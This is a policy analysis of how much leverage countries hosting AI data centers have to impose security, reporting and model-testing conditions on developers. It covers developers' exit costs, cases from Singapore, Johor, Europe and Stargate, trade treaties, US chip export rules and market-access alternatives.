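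A host could enforce a safety condition by cutting a data center's power, using equipment similar to what Texas already requires. Under a 2025 state law, new electricity users of 75 MW or more generally have to install technology that lets the grid operator reduce their supply when it has to order blackouts. The law doesn't regulate what data centers compute, and developers would probably object more to power cuts that did, because a power shortage usually ends within hours or days, while a dispute with a foreign government could last for months.

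## Would developers take their data centers elsewhere?

The more a developer would lose by moving, the less seriously a host should take its threat to build elsewhere. For AI data centers, the biggest loss is usually time. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modeled a 100 MW site in each of ten countries and estimated that a one-year delay would cost an American site $543 million over its life, more than a doubling of its electricity price would.

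### What leaving would cost

A developer has a financial reason to leave if:

cost of the condition > site's advantage + cost of delay in moving

The site's advantage is whatever makes it more profitable than the best alternative, such as cheaper power or lower taxes. The cost of the condition has four parts:

- Compliance: guards, hardware, security officers, monitors and paperwork.
- Release delay: income the developer loses while testers examine a new model.
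- Exposure of secrets: the chance that a tester or inspector leaks something valuable, multiplied by the damage.
- Precedent: the cost of meeting the same terms in other countries that copy them.

Suppose a host is about to approve a 500 MW site on the draft terms. The developer's best alternative is in another country, where the site would open six months later and electricity costs 25 percent more. By Phillips-Robins and colleagues' estimates, the delay would cost a 100 MW site $353 million and the higher electricity price would cost it $110 million. They expect most costs to grow in proportion to a site's size, so moving the 500 MW project would cost about five times the combined amount, or $2.3 billion.

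The table compares this with the cost of the condition, treating the developer and the hyperscaler it rents from as one company. The assumptions in the last column are illustrative guesses. The table counts yearly costs for 12 years and discounts them at 6 percent, the rate Phillips-Robins and colleagues use.

| Cost, $ million | Security and reporting only | With model testing | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
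| Compliance | 220 | 220 | $50 million at the start, then $20 million a year |
| Release delay | 0 | 630 | Three tests a year, each costing 5% of a month's revenue at the site |
| Exposure of secrets | 50 | 150 | A 0.5% or 1.5% chance of a leak that does $10 billion of damage |
| Direct cost | 270 | 1,000 | |
| Precedent | 810 | 3,000 | Three other sites of the same size end up with the same terms |
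| Total cost of the condition | 1,080 | 4,000 | |
| Cost of leaving | 2,300 | 2,300 | |

Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a new 100 MW site earns nearly $200 million a month, and that this falls to tens of millions before the owner replaces the chips. For monthly revenue, the table uses an average of $100 million, or $500 million for the larger site.

Compliance costs little compared with building the site. Industry estimates for a complete AI data center, including chips, range from about $35 billion to $60 billion per gigawatt. At $40 billion per gigawatt, the 500 MW site would cost $20 billion, and compliance would add about 1 percent.

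The developer would leave because of the precedent that accepting the terms would set. The full package, including testing, directly costs less than half as much as moving, so a developer that cared only about this site would stay. But suppose it plans ten more foreign sites of this size and thinks that accepting the terms here would raise each host's chance of getting the same terms by 30 percentage points. It would then expect to face them at three more sites, and refusing would be cheaper. Refusing becomes cheaper once the developer expects the terms to spread to more than about 1.3 other sites. Without the testing requirement, it would stay even if it expected them to spread to three.

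The developer's decision also depends on how much it trusts the host. If it thought the chance of a leak was 15 percent instead of 1.5 percent, the expected cost of exposure would be $1.5 billion, and the developer would leave because of the testing requirement even if nobody copied the terms.

The developer can afford the testing term partly because it applies only at the site. The developer remains free to release a model from Texas, which weakens the condition but makes it easier to accept. If each test instead required holding back a model worldwide for a month, at a cost of 5 percent of a $5 billion monthly income, three tests a year would cost about $6.3 billion over the 12 years.

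The timing of the request can change the result more than any of these guesses. In the example, the developer has already chosen the site and would lose six months by moving. If the host had published its terms earlier, the developer could have compared countries before starting anywhere. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a British site takes ten months longer than an American one to start running. A British official who raised testing at the first meeting would therefore be asking the developer to accept both testing and a slower site. A threatened American tax on foreign sites would weaken the official's position further.

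### Does leverage shift once the site is built?

A host may hope for better terms after construction. In *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), the economist Raymond Vernon described what became known as the obsolescing bargain. Before a foreign company digs a mine, it can choose among countries, so the host offers generous terms. Once the mine is running, the company can't move it, the risk that justified those terms has passed, and local officials know more about the business, so the host demands a larger share. Chile nationalized its big American-owned copper mines in 1971.

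Data centers fit this pattern only partly. At the usual 80–20 split between computing equipment and everything else, the 500 MW site would have about $4 billion in buildings, cooling and electrical works, which the owner couldn't move. The other $16 billion would be mostly chips, which usually arrive at the end of construction. If the host changed its terms just before the chips arrived, the owner might send them to another site.

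Chips also wear out or become outdated much faster than a mine is depleted. Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume that owners replace them every four years. The host's leverage would therefore peak soon after new chips were installed, then decline as they aged and the owner got closer to deciding where to spend the next $16 billion. The host would keep some leverage because the site would still have a working grid connection, which might take years to get elsewhere.

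Companies that plan repeated expansions can also punish a host by building the next phase in another country. The political scientist Stephen Kobrin found in 1987 that manufacturers in developing countries, unlike mining and oil companies, did not steadily lose bargaining power to their hosts. A company that keeps bringing in new technology, such as a new generation of chips every four years, has something to offer at every stage.

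The bigger problem for a host is that the company with money sunk in a data center may not be the one developing the models. At Narvik, Nscale is tied to the buildings, but OpenAI could drop its plans without abandoning anything it had built. Operators and chip owners may accept tougher security terms late in a project because they can't easily leave, but model testing requires the agreement of the developer, which may have only a lease to give up.

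### Where Singapore's data centers went

Singapore provides the clearest evidence that companies will move. It had more than 70 data centers with about 1,000 MW of computing capacity in 2021, according to the law firm Rajah & Tann's *Building Green Data Centres* (2022). It paused new sites from 2019 to 2022 to limit their environmental impact. The Star's *Singapore unlikely to draw large data centre investments* (2024) reports a rapid migration to Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait, and to the nearby Indonesian island of Batam.

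Johor gained much more data center capacity than Batam. AMRO's *Data Center Boom in Malaysia* (2026), from a regional economic research office, puts Johor's capacity at almost zero in 2020 and 397 MW in 2024, with another 899 MW to come. iTnews Asia's *Singapore's new data centre rules may not fulfil local demand* lists two early Batam projects, of 28 MW and 30 MW.

Some published figures for Johor are much higher. Fortune (2025) gave over 1,500 MW for 2024, but the research firm DC Byte (2024) had already counted that much in February of that year by including sites under construction, committed or at an early stage. Even approved power overstates actual use. In April 2026, Malaysia's data centers were drawing 1,102 MW in total, just over half of the 2,050 MW they had approval for, according to EdgeProp (2026).

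Singapore's pause can't explain all of this growth. AMRO also credits Malaysia's cheap electricity, plentiful water and low risk of natural disasters, and demand for AI was rising everywhere. Johor was also unusually easy to move to, because a company there could still use Singapore's undersea cables, call on its engineers and serve the same customers with little delay. A developer leaving Norway for Abu Dhabi would give up more than one leaving Singapore for Johor.

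The pause was also a ban, so companies had no terms to accept. Their response after Singapore reopened is a better guide to how they react to conditions. Singapore offered at most 60 MW of new capacity a year, according to iTnews Asia, and a site's total power use could be no more than 1.3 times the power that reached its computers. AMRO thinks these terms could work for some smaller operators but were less attractive to hyperscalers. Singapore announced at least 300 MW more in 2024. In *Singapore launches 200MW data centre call for application*, Mallesons expected strong competition for the first 200 MW, despite demanding economic and environmental criteria. Four operators won that capacity, which shows that some companies will accept strict terms to be in Singapore, though not on the scale that frontier training needs.

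Johor has since become stricter too. It rejected around 30 percent of the applications it received between June and October 2024, mostly because the operators had not shown that they would use resources sustainably. According to Gulf Times' *Malaysia’s data centre boom faces scrutiny over power, water, community impact* (2026), developers must show where the electricity for new projects will come from, and the state has banned two types of data center that use a lot of water.

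Investment in Johor continued. In October 2026, the Singapore-based developer DayOne secured another 15 billion ringgit ($3.67 billion) for its sites there, doubling its Johor financing (Hsiao 2026, *DayOne doubles Johor data center financing to MYR30 billion*). According to EdgeProp, Malaysia's trade ministry denied that Johor had driven investment away by deferring new data centers until 2027, but the ministry has an obvious interest in saying so. But a director at the property firm Savills told Gulf Times that he was already seeing more interest in Thailand.

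Johor's experience suggests that a host can add conditions after it becomes popular without losing the companies it already has. However, water and power conditions differ from model testing because an operator can meet them with better equipment, without the AI developer's involvement.

### Amsterdam and Dublin

Developers responded more slowly and in more scattered ways when European cities limited data centers. Amsterdam and neighboring Haarlemmermeer stopped approving new sites in July 2019. A year later, Amsterdam allowed growth of about 670 megavolt-amperes (roughly 670 megawatts) by 2030, but only in certain areas. When the national government restricted hyperscale sites in 2022, it exempted two northern areas where Microsoft and Google had already built, so some growth could move from Amsterdam to other parts of the Netherlands.

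Dublin's moratorium on new grid connections didn't stop data center growth in Ireland. Official statistics imply that the average power draw of the country's data centers rose from about 460 MW in 2021 to almost 800 MW in 2024, as companies that already had connections kept filling their sites.

The refused megawatts are hard to trace to particular places, because a company turned away from Amsterdam or Dublin could choose among a dozen other European markets. Phillips-Robins and colleagues relay one report of developers turning to Belgium to avoid Germany's congested grid. In all of these cases the companies were short of power or permission, and none left because a host wanted to examine an AI model.

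### Why Stargate projects stalled

OpenAI's retreats from its Stargate projects are a more direct test, because a frontier developer made the decision. In Britain, the company blamed regulation as well as energy prices. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment who studies how countries without frontier developers can gain influence over AI, told 80,000 Hours that the complaint about regulation concerned copyright. Britain had no binding safety condition for OpenAI to object to.

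The case still matters for host conditions because it shows that a frontier developer will pause a prominent project and publicly blame the host's rules. Companies have a reason to blame regulation even when money is the main problem, since a government can change its rules more easily than its electricity prices. According to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, industrial electricity costs about three times as much in Britain as in the United States. That difference alone would be enough to cause the project difficulty.

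Norway lost OpenAI as a prospective tenant at Narvik but kept the project because Microsoft took its place. A host with a powered site can do without one developer if another wants the space, though a testing condition might deter all of them.

Iran has threatened OpenAI's planned Stargate site in the Gulf. Its drone strikes in March 2026 also damaged three Amazon data centers in the region, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas*. A developer that left the Gulf because of this danger might pay a lot for a safe site elsewhere.

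### What rival hosts offer

Developers that want to leave have plenty of offers. India has announced a 20-year tax holiday for foreign data center operators that serve customers worldwide. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that the holiday could save an eligible 100 MW site more than half a billion dollars. For a 500 MW site, that would be over $2.5 billion, slightly more than the total cost of leaving in the example. But they expect a site on India's grid to take 39 months to start running, so a developer would lose some of the saving to delay.

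Saudi Arabia's draft Global AI Hub Law, published in April 2025, would let certain data centers operate under the law of a foreign state. An American company could then run a site in Saudi Arabia mainly under American rules. This is nearly the opposite of a host condition, since Saudi Arabia would attract the site by giving up part of its power to regulate it.

Smaller countries are also competing. Trinidad and Tobago signed agreements with American technology companies in July 2026, and Mauritius and Costa Rica hope to attract AI data centers, according to GZERO Media (2026). Heather West, an analyst at Eurasia Group, told GZERO Media that companies can train models almost anywhere with enough power but need to run them closer to users. If West is right, hosts have the least leverage over training, the activity they have the most reason to supervise. Phillips-Robins and colleagues think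 that distance matters little for most AI services today, so the difference between training and running models may be smaller than West suggests.

Generous terms don't guarantee investment. AMRO attributes Indonesia's weaker results partly to complicated approvals and slow tax exemptions, while Malaysia has clearer rules and a stronger reputation for enforcing the law. Malaysia's tax incentives come with conditions, including hiring local staff and supporting local suppliers. A company may prefer a country that sets clear conditions to one that sets none but takes a year longer to approve a project.

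### Why developers might accept

The exit calculation assumes that the developer has an alternative site. A developer that is short of powered sites everywhere would rather have both sites, so refusing the host's terms would mean doing without 500 MW of computing. Phillips-Robins and colleagues value a 100 MW site at about $10 billion over its life, so the loss could be many times the $2.3 billion in the example. But a developer that is short of chips rather than electricity can install the chips it has somewhere else.

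Electricity is certainly hard to get. Phillips-Robins and colleagues collected these reported waits for a data center's grid connection:

| Place | Reported wait |
|---|---|
| Netherlands | Up to 10 years |
| Germany | Up to 7 years |
| Northern Virginia | Up to 7 years |
| United Kingdom | 5–7 years |
| California | 3 years |
| Malaysia | Under 3 years |

On-site gas turbines can shorten the wait for power, but large ones now take two to three years or more to arrive. A long queue for grid connections helps a host only if the host can let a favored project skip it; otherwise, it gives developers a reason to build elsewhere.

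Resistance is also growing in the United States, the most obvious place for an American developer to return to. Legislators in Virginia, Georgia and Oklahoma have proposed bills to block new data centers. The largest companies have begun to make concessions. Microsoft said in March 2026 that it would stop asking local governments to sign non-disclosure agreements about its sites, and Google followed (Cooter, 2026, *Hyperscalers allow more scrutiny of controversial data center plans*). Amazon promised in October to disclose more about its energy and water use, and Meta said it was reviewing its own secrecy agreements.

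These concessions show that organized opposition can change how hyperscalers behave, even though each town has little power alone. But a company gives up far less by telling residents how much water it will use than by letting a foreign government fine-tune an unreleased model. Companies similarly fear setting a precedent in both cases, and they gave in on secrecy only after many communities had complained.

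### Do most hosts have too little compute?

Leicht's *Datacenter Delusions* (2025) argued that most countries were building too little compute to gain much influence. By comparison, a major oil power in the 2010s controlled around 5 percent of world production, enough to hurt its customers by selling less. Leicht thought the Emirates might reach 5 to 10 percent of the world's compute if their plans went well. The EU's planned gigafactories and France's more ambitious projects together might reach only 2 percent by early 2027.

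Leicht acknowledges that the comparison has limits. A country can't stockpile AI computing, so a cutoff would hurt immediately, and a host might need less than 5 percent. But unlike oil in the ground, chips age, so a host depends on a steady supply of new ones from the United States. A host that provoked the US government could lose its leverage within a few years.

Leicht was more optimistic about hosts whose sites serve frontier developers. In March 2026, after the US government threatened to bar defense contractors from using Anthropic's products, his *Can You Poach A Frontier Lab?* dismissed the idea that Anthropic could move to Europe, because Europe had nowhere near enough compute. But he argued that allied countries should try to host a substantial minority of American developers' capacity. If a developer then broke a contract to supply its latest models, the host could shut down the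 developer's data center there.

He later proposed a trade along these lines, in which a country would offer a developer about a gigawatt of capacity within one to two years, and the developer would guarantee to sell its models there on the same terms as in the United States. The developer would then have its own reasons to lobby Washington against cutting that country off. In *Building liberal compute*, Grimm likewise expects Europe's access to become harder to restrict once several companies have infrastructure there.

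Leicht knew of no country that had yet made such a deal. Access is also easier to ask for than testing, because a developer usually wants to sell its models anyway. Still, under both this proposal and a safety condition, a government offers a site in return for a promise about the model. A government that used its leverage to secure access might have little left to require testing.

The 5 percent threshold is probably too high for a safety condition. A country needs a large share of world supply to affect world prices, but it can bargain with one developer if it hosts a site that the developer would not want to lose. Leicht puts the capacity of the Amazon campus that serves Anthropic at 2.2 gigawatts, so a 500 MW site would be almost a quarter as large. Anthropic would notice the loss of a site that size, though it could continue without it.

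### What is a secure site worth?

A host can attract developers by offering good security and a low risk of attack. Lawfare argues that a developer that chooses a foreign data center on price alone could lose far more than it saves through stolen technology or disruption, and calls for secure hubs abroad. If developers agree, part of a security condition adds nothing to their costs, because they would have paid for the same guards and hardware anyway.

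Phillips-Robins and colleagues' war scenarios give a rough idea of what physical safety is worth. Before the war with Iran, they rated a site in the Emirates 3.5 percent more valuable than an American one. A long war, with a year's delay, higher building costs and expensive insurance, would leave it 7.8 percent less valuable. That change of about 11 percentage points would cost a 500 MW site roughly $5.6 billion, more than the full package of conditions in the example. The scenarios are guesses about one region. Many safe countries also compete for data centers, so no single host could charge close to the full amount for safety.

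rebuilding.tech's *Establishing Special Compute Zones* proposes the same kind of bargain within the United States. The federal government would offer fast permits and help with power for AI clusters of at least 5 GW, and in return companies would have to protect them against attacks by foreign states. The proposal argues that strong security puts a company at a disadvantage if its rivals don't pay for it too, and that faster construction could make up for the cost. A foreign host could offer the same trade if it could build faster.

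### Which hosts could hold out?

The table gives a judgment of what each host could get from an American developer that has a reasonable alternative. It assumes that the hosts act separately and have not agreed to avoid undercutting one another.

| Host | Strength | Weakness | Terms it could probably hold out for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway or Finland | Cheap clean power, cool climate, far from the Gulf war | Each is a good substitute for the other | Security and reporting |
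| United Kingdom | An experienced testing institute | Slow connections, expensive electricity | Security and reporting, if it speeds up the connection |
| Singapore | More demand than space | Sites too small for frontier training | Security and reporting, perhaps testing at a few sites |
| Malaysia | Large sites next to Singapore | Thailand and Indonesia are close | Security and reporting |
| India | Huge market, large tax holiday | Slow power | Security and reporting as a condition of the tax holiday |
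| United Arab Emirates | Speed and scale | War risk, need for American chips | Possibly testing, if Washington agreed |

The Emirates have the largest planned sites, but Leicht notes that persuading Washington to export the chips was already difficult, so they could not ask for much more. Singapore, by contrast, can choose among applicants, but a developer that refuses its terms loses only about 50 MW.

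The other hosts could improve their position by helping sites open sooner. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a three-month delay costs a 100 MW site $178 million, which suggests that opening the 500 MW site three months sooner would be worth about $890 million. That is over three times the direct cost of security and reporting in the example, and almost enough to pay for testing as well. A host could write the offer into the approval, guaranteeing a connection date to a company that accepts the terms and leaving one that refuses in the ordinary queue.

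Even if a host tested models quickly, a developer would still fear that ten other governments will each want their own test. The host could reduce that fear by accepting results from the British or American institute when they cover the same model and the same risks. The developer would then lose much less if other countries copied the terms, because one round of testing could satisfy several of them.

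## Could treaties or the United States block host conditions?

Trade and investment treaties would probably allow most of the draft terms for a 500 MW site. A host would risk violating the treaties mainly if it demanded the model weights or changed the terms after a company had built the site. The US government is the bigger obstacle. It controls exports of the best chips, and in November 2026 President Trump threatened to tax American companies that build data centers abroad.

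### Rules on foreign investment

Many hosts belong to the Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP), whose members include Australia, Japan, Malaysia, Singapore and the United Kingdom. The United States withdrew from the original version in 2017. Norway and the United Arab Emirates aren't members.

Article 9.10 limits performance requirements, which are demands that a government attaches to an investment, usually to help its own economy. For example, a member can't make a company use local parts or transfer a particular technology or other proprietary knowledge to someone in the country. The scope clause in Global Affairs Canada's *Consolidated TPP Text* applies the article to all investments in a member's territory, so it covers an American hyperscaler's site in Malaysia. But the article forbids only the demands it lists, and those don't include requirements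 for guards, access logs, independent assessors or incident reports.

Testing requirements come closer to what the article forbids. Officials who send prompts through an interface learn what a model can do but not how to build it. The same is mostly true of fine-tuning. Full access to the model's internals would be harder to defend, and demanding a copy of the weights would come very close to violating the article.

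A shorter list of prohibitions applies when a government attaches conditions to an advantage such as tax relief. It still forbids conditions that favor local goods, but not those that require technology transfer. The EU's agreement with Canada, as reproduced by Lewik, has a similar two-part ban. So tax incentives, which a developer can easily decline, are legally among the safest ways to ask for testing. Britain's Data Centre Covenant asks strategic sites to favor British suppliers, which may be harder to defend legally than asking for model tests.

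### Source code, data and the exceptions

Article 14.17 forbids members from requiring access to source code as a condition for importing, distributing, selling or using software. It protects only software owned by a person of another member country (IP-Watch, 2015), so a model owned by an American company would fall outside it. The article also covers only mass-market software and excludes software used for critical infrastructure. A developer would also struggle to argue that model weights are source code, because they are numbers produced by training.

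The United States has stricter terms with Japan. Their 2019 digital trade agreement also protects algorithms expressed in source code, but it lets regulators demand the code for a specific investigation, inspection or examination if they protect it from disclosure.

The CPTPP's data rules could affect one security measure, a hardware limit on outgoing data. Members must let companies covered by the agreement send information across borders for their business, and such a limit restricts that. The agreement's text, published by Open Rights Group as *Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership*, allows restrictions for a legitimate public policy objective if they go no further than necessary and aren't a disguised barrier to trade. A limit that slowed the theft of model weights but still let answers reach customers should meet those conditions.

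If a condition did conflict with the agreement, the host could try several defenses:

- Essential security. A member can take measures that it considers necessary to protect its own essential security interests. This wording leaves much of the judgment to the host and suits rules against stolen weights or AI-assisted cyberattacks.
- Life and health. A member can require a technology transfer if this is necessary to protect human life or health and the measure isn't arbitrary. Tests for help with biological weapons fit this best.
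- Listed exceptions. Members can exempt existing laws and whole sectors in annexes. The source code article is subject to some of these exemptions, according to Thư viện Pháp luật's *Hiệp định TPP* (2015), so the answer can differ from host to host.

Canada Gazette's *Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership* (2020) refers to reinforcing governments' right to regulate in the public interest. The investment chapter's article on regulatory objectives is a weaker defense than that suggests, because it protects only measures that already comply with the rest of the chapter.

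The draft testing term is particularly weak under the life and health exception. A developer could still serve an untested model from Texas, so it could question whether the term is necessary to protect anyone. The host would have a stronger defense if it applied the same test to models served from abroad.

| CPTPP rule | Security standards | Incident reporting | Safety testing access |
|---|---|---|---|
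| Performance requirements (9.10) | Allowed, unless the host insists on local technology | Allowed | Prompts and fine-tuning probably allowed; taking the weights probably not |
| Source code (14.17) | No conflict | No conflict | No conflict if testers don't ask for code |
| Data transfers (14.11) | Limits on outgoing data need a justification | No conflict | No conflict |

### Could an investor claim compensation?

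Under the CPTPP, only an investor from another member country can take a host to arbitration, according to the definitions in DFAT's *Chapter 9 Investment*. Nscale, as a British company, could bring a claim against Malaysia. Microsoft could do so only through a subsidiary in another member country, and Malaysia could reject the claim if the subsidiary did no substantial business in that country.

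Suppose Nscale had built a site in Malaysia, and the government then added a testing condition that drove away the only tenant. Nscale would first have to spend six months seeking a settlement. It could then argue in arbitration that Malaysia had imposed a banned performance requirement, treated it unfairly or in effect expropriated the site. The arbitrators could award money but couldn't order Malaysia to drop the condition. If the lost lease resembled Microsoft's first contract at Narvik, Nscale would lose about $1.2 billion in rent for each year the site stood empty.

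Nscale would probably lose an expropriation claim. Under the agreement, nondiscriminatory rules designed to protect public welfare count as expropriation only in rare circumstances, and disappointing an investor's expectations isn't enough to make treatment unfair. The claim would be weaker still if Malaysia had published the term before Nscale invested. A host that wants to tighten its rules later should therefore say so in the original approval, as Singapore does by keeping the power to change license conditions.

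American companies have more direct rights in some countries. The US agreement with Singapore lets investors bring claims and has its own ban on forced technology transfer, while the US agreement with Australia gives investors no general right to arbitration.

Newer American deals may be more restrictive. In October 2025 Malaysia promised the United States that it wouldn't require American companies to transfer or give access to technology, source code or other proprietary knowledge as a condition of doing business. "Access" is broader than "transfer", and a developer could argue that it covers deep model testing. But the deal's future is uncertain because Malaysia made it to reduce tariffs that the US Supreme Court struck down in February 2026.

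### Trump's threat to tax foreign data centers

At a White House press conference on November 20, 2026, Trump said the United States would put a "tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centers in other countries. He said he hadn't yet told his officials. His one example was a project in Finland, which he said his administration would not allow (Mollman 2026, *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas*). He didn't name the company. Google had announced a €13 billion investment in four Finnish sites in September (Stan 2026, *Trump says he will tax US companies that build data centres abroad*).

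The president didn't specify a rate, date or legal basis for the tax. The White House repeated his remarks in a summary but set out no policy that day, and no bill or order appears to have followed by December 5. Only Congress can impose federal taxes (Bragg, 2026, *Trump floats taxing U.S. companies constructing data centers overseas*). Democrats won control of Congress in the November elections, which could make the promise harder to keep, according to The Verge (cited in Inquisitr, 2026, *Trump threatens 'tremendous tax' on companies building data centers abroad*). The president could try to penalize companies another way, but a charge on exported chips might violate the constitutional ban on export taxes.

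Even if Congress never passes a tax, the threat of one gives a company a reason to delay a foreign project. If Congress did pass one, its effect on hosts would depend on whether it applied to sites they had already approved.

Suppose a developer values a 500 MW site in the host country at $3 billion more than one in the United States, and a site in a third country at $0.7 billion more than the US one. Moving from the host country to the third country would cost it $2.3 billion, as in the earlier example. The table shows how much a condition could cost the developer before it left.

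| Tax on each new foreign site | Limit for a new site | Limit for an approved site that is exempt |
|---|---|---|
| None | $2.3 billion | $2.3 billion |
| $1 billion | $2 billion | $3 billion |
| $4 billion | None: the developer builds in the United States | $3 billion |

The tax can only reduce what the host of a new site can ask for. A $1 billion tax makes the third country worse for the developer than the United States, so the developer would threaten to build in the United States instead. A $4 billion tax would end the project even if the host asked for nothing. But a developer with an exempt site couldn't credibly threaten to move to a third country, where it would have to pay the tax, so its host could ask for more than before.

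The tax might also change who builds. Trump spoke of American companies that build abroad, so the tax might not apply when Microsoft rents from Nscale. If the law didn't cover renting, American companies could rent more sites from foreign operators, and hosts would depend even more on pass-through clauses to apply their conditions to the developer.

Not every project could return to the United States, either. Axios reporter Ina Fried, whom Bragg quotes, notes that companies often need foreign sites for reliability, fast responses and compliance with local data laws. American voters are also resisting new data centers. Bragg reports that they favored limiting development in 52 of 53 ballot measures through November 2026. However, the Senate passed a bill on November 19 to speed up permits for power plants and transmission lines, which could make building in the United States easier if it becomes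 law.

### Chip licenses as a second set of conditions

American regulators have no direct authority over most foreign data centers, as Lawfare notes, but Washington can attach conditions to the chips inside them. In October 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* created a US Commerce Department pre-approval for overseas data centers. An approved operator could receive chips without a separate license for each shipment. It had to meet physical and cybersecurity standards, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that operators might have to give details of their customers, and that the host government had to assure Washington that the technology would be safe and secure.

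The United States places a similar condition on exports of certain chips to China. Exporters must certify that the Chinese recipient has demonstrated sufficient security procedures (Federal Register, 2026).

A host's security condition could therefore cost a company little extra if the host accepted the same evidence. The United States has already used access to chips to get security promises from foreign sites, so it would look inconsistent if it objected to a host asking for the same protections. But the American terms are meant mainly to keep chips and computing power away from China, and they don't give the host any right to test a model.

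The latest rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on November 19, the day before Trump's tax threat. It requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts companies with American headquarters if certain reports are filed. The rule therefore favors American companies' projects in those countries, whereas the tax would discourage them. It also makes an American hyperscaler that rejects Malaysia's terms harder to replace, because a local operator would need a license.

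The rule's limits on serving Chinese companies apply above 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is roughly 760 H100 chips, which would need about 1.3 MW by the earlier power calculation. Sites far smaller than those used for frontier training may therefore have to check their customers.

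### Can a developer share test results with a host?

American law doesn't generally stop a developer from letting foreign officials test a model through an interface. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that the Commerce Department has long held that remote use of software on an American server is not an export, provided the user can't download it and receives no code, license key or controlled technology. The new rule narrows this position but doesn't reverse it.

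Sharing weights is also less restricted than it would have been under the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule. That January 2025 rule required licenses to export the weights of the most advanced models, according to GAO, the US Congress's audit office. The government never enforced it, and the November 2026 rule removes the Diffusion Rule's export classification for weights. Other controls could still apply to a particular model.

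Whether a test report is controlled depends more on its contents than on the score. A statement that a model failed a biological weapons test is unlikely to be controlled, but a transcript with working instructions could contain controlled technology. A transcript with nuclear weapon designs could be secret by law even if a private company produced it. If American agencies ran classified tests, the developer couldn't give Norway the results without permission, so a host that planned to rely on American test results would depend on the US government to release them.

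Incident reports should be easier to share, because export rules on cybersecurity technology have exceptions for disclosing vulnerabilities and responding to incidents. A report could give the time of a break-in and the systems the intruder reached without including any model weights.

The US government could still tighten the rules quickly. The Commerce Department can tell an individual company that certain exports need a license, as it told Nvidia in August 2022 about chips for China, six weeks before it published general rules. A developer that had promised to let a host test its models might then have to break either American law or its agreement with the host. In that case, the draft terms should keep the new model off the site until testing becomes lawful, without fining the developer for the delay.

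### Trade threats

In August 2025 Trump also threatened higher tariffs and restrictions on American chips for countries whose digital taxes or regulations he considered discriminatory. The chip restrictions would hurt a host state most, because its data centers need new chips every few years.

US pressure can get other countries to change their digital policies. In June 2025, Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its digital services tax, and Canada dropped the tax two days later, just before the first payments were due. That December, the United States reportedly paused a technology agreement with Britain, partly over British digital policy.

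The US government can respond formally under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974. The US Trade Representative investigates whether a foreign practice is unreasonable or discriminatory and burdens American commerce, and can then impose tariffs or restrict services. The November chip rule lists other penalties for countries that tolerate its evasion, including import restrictions and a lower status in the export control system. Those penalties don't concern safety conditions, but Washington might use similar ones in a dispute over data centers.

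A testing condition could look discriminatory even if worded neutrally, since most of the frontier developers it affected would be American. A host could reduce that risk by applying the same terms to Chinese and domestic developers and by asking for tests like those American companies already accept at home. Security and reporting terms should provoke less opposition, because they also protect American technology.

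### The American case for allied sites

Some policy experts in Washington think the United States should build more with its allies. Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that democracies have limited time to take the lead in AI infrastructure. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests mutual fast tracks for allied investment, joint research on frontier AI safety and security, and common standards for transparency and incident reporting. A US government that followed this advice would have a reason to support a host's reporting requirement, since it would want similar reports itself.

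Ten days after Trump's threat, *The Answer to America's Data Center Problem* (Duncan, Constant and colleagues, 2026) proposed global partnerships. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, had recommended that the United States keep developing secure data centers with the Emirates and Saudi Arabia, but with safeguards to stop either country from overtaking it in computing power.

Not all of these experts want hosts to have more power. Brookings warns that foreign governments may be able to compel companies to disclose data or change their operations, and that hosts could gain leverage over American decisions. It still thinks some workloads can go abroad, and asks which ones should go to which countries and under what conditions. By that reasoning, Washington might accept a Norwegian inspector who checks locks and access logs but resist a Norwegian order to change a model.

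Trump himself is less open to cooperation. According to Stan, he said at the same press conference that the United States would join a new AI program with Australia, India and Japan only "on a limited basis".

A host that needs American chip licenses could bring up its own conditions while negotiating for the licenses. The Emirates, for instance, could ask Washington to accept one independent security assessment for both the export license and the local permit. They could then present model testing as a joint exercise with the American institute. A developer would find that harder to refuse than a demand from Abu Dhabi alone.

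## Is market access a stronger lever than site approval?

A country can also use a market access rule, which places duties on a company that offers a model to users in the country, wherever the company's computers are. Such a rule would cover a model that a developer served from Texas, so it would close the gap that weakened the draft testing term for the 500 MW site.

A country with many paying customers will usually get more leverage from market access than from site approval. Developers may value a small country with plenty of electricity more for its sites than for its customers. Market access rules also don't cover models that never reach a market.

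### Comparing the levers

| | Market access rule | Site condition |
|---|---|---|
| Company it binds | The developer | The operator, and the developer through a contract or license |
| Trigger | Offering a model to users in the country | Building, powering or running a data center there |
| Cost of leaving | Profit from the country's users | Delay and extra cost of building elsewhere |
| What escapes | Some models that a company uses only internally, and copies of models that anyone can download | Any model that runs only abroad |

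A rough calculation shows how much market size matters. Suppose a developer earns $60 billion a year worldwide and keeps 30 percent of that after the cost of serving its customers. Over 12 years, discounted at 6 percent as in the earlier exit calculation, those profits are worth about $151 billion. If the EU accounts for a fifth of the developer's sales, leaving it would cost about $30 billion. Leaving a country with 0.5 percent of sales would cost about $750 million, much less than the $2.3 billion cost of moving the 500 MW site. Leaving a country's market would cost more than moving the site if the country accounted for more than about 1.5 percent of sales.

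This assumes that the developer can't sell the same compute to anyone else. If it has more customers than its chips can serve, leaving a market costs it less, because it can use those chips for customers in other countries. A compute shortage also makes powered sites more valuable, so hosts gain leverage and market regulators lose it.

### How the EU reaches models trained abroad

The EU AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, regardless of where the company is based (*Article 2*) or where the model was trained. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a company does this when it first makes the model available there, for example through a download, a cloud service or an API (an interface that lets other software use the model).

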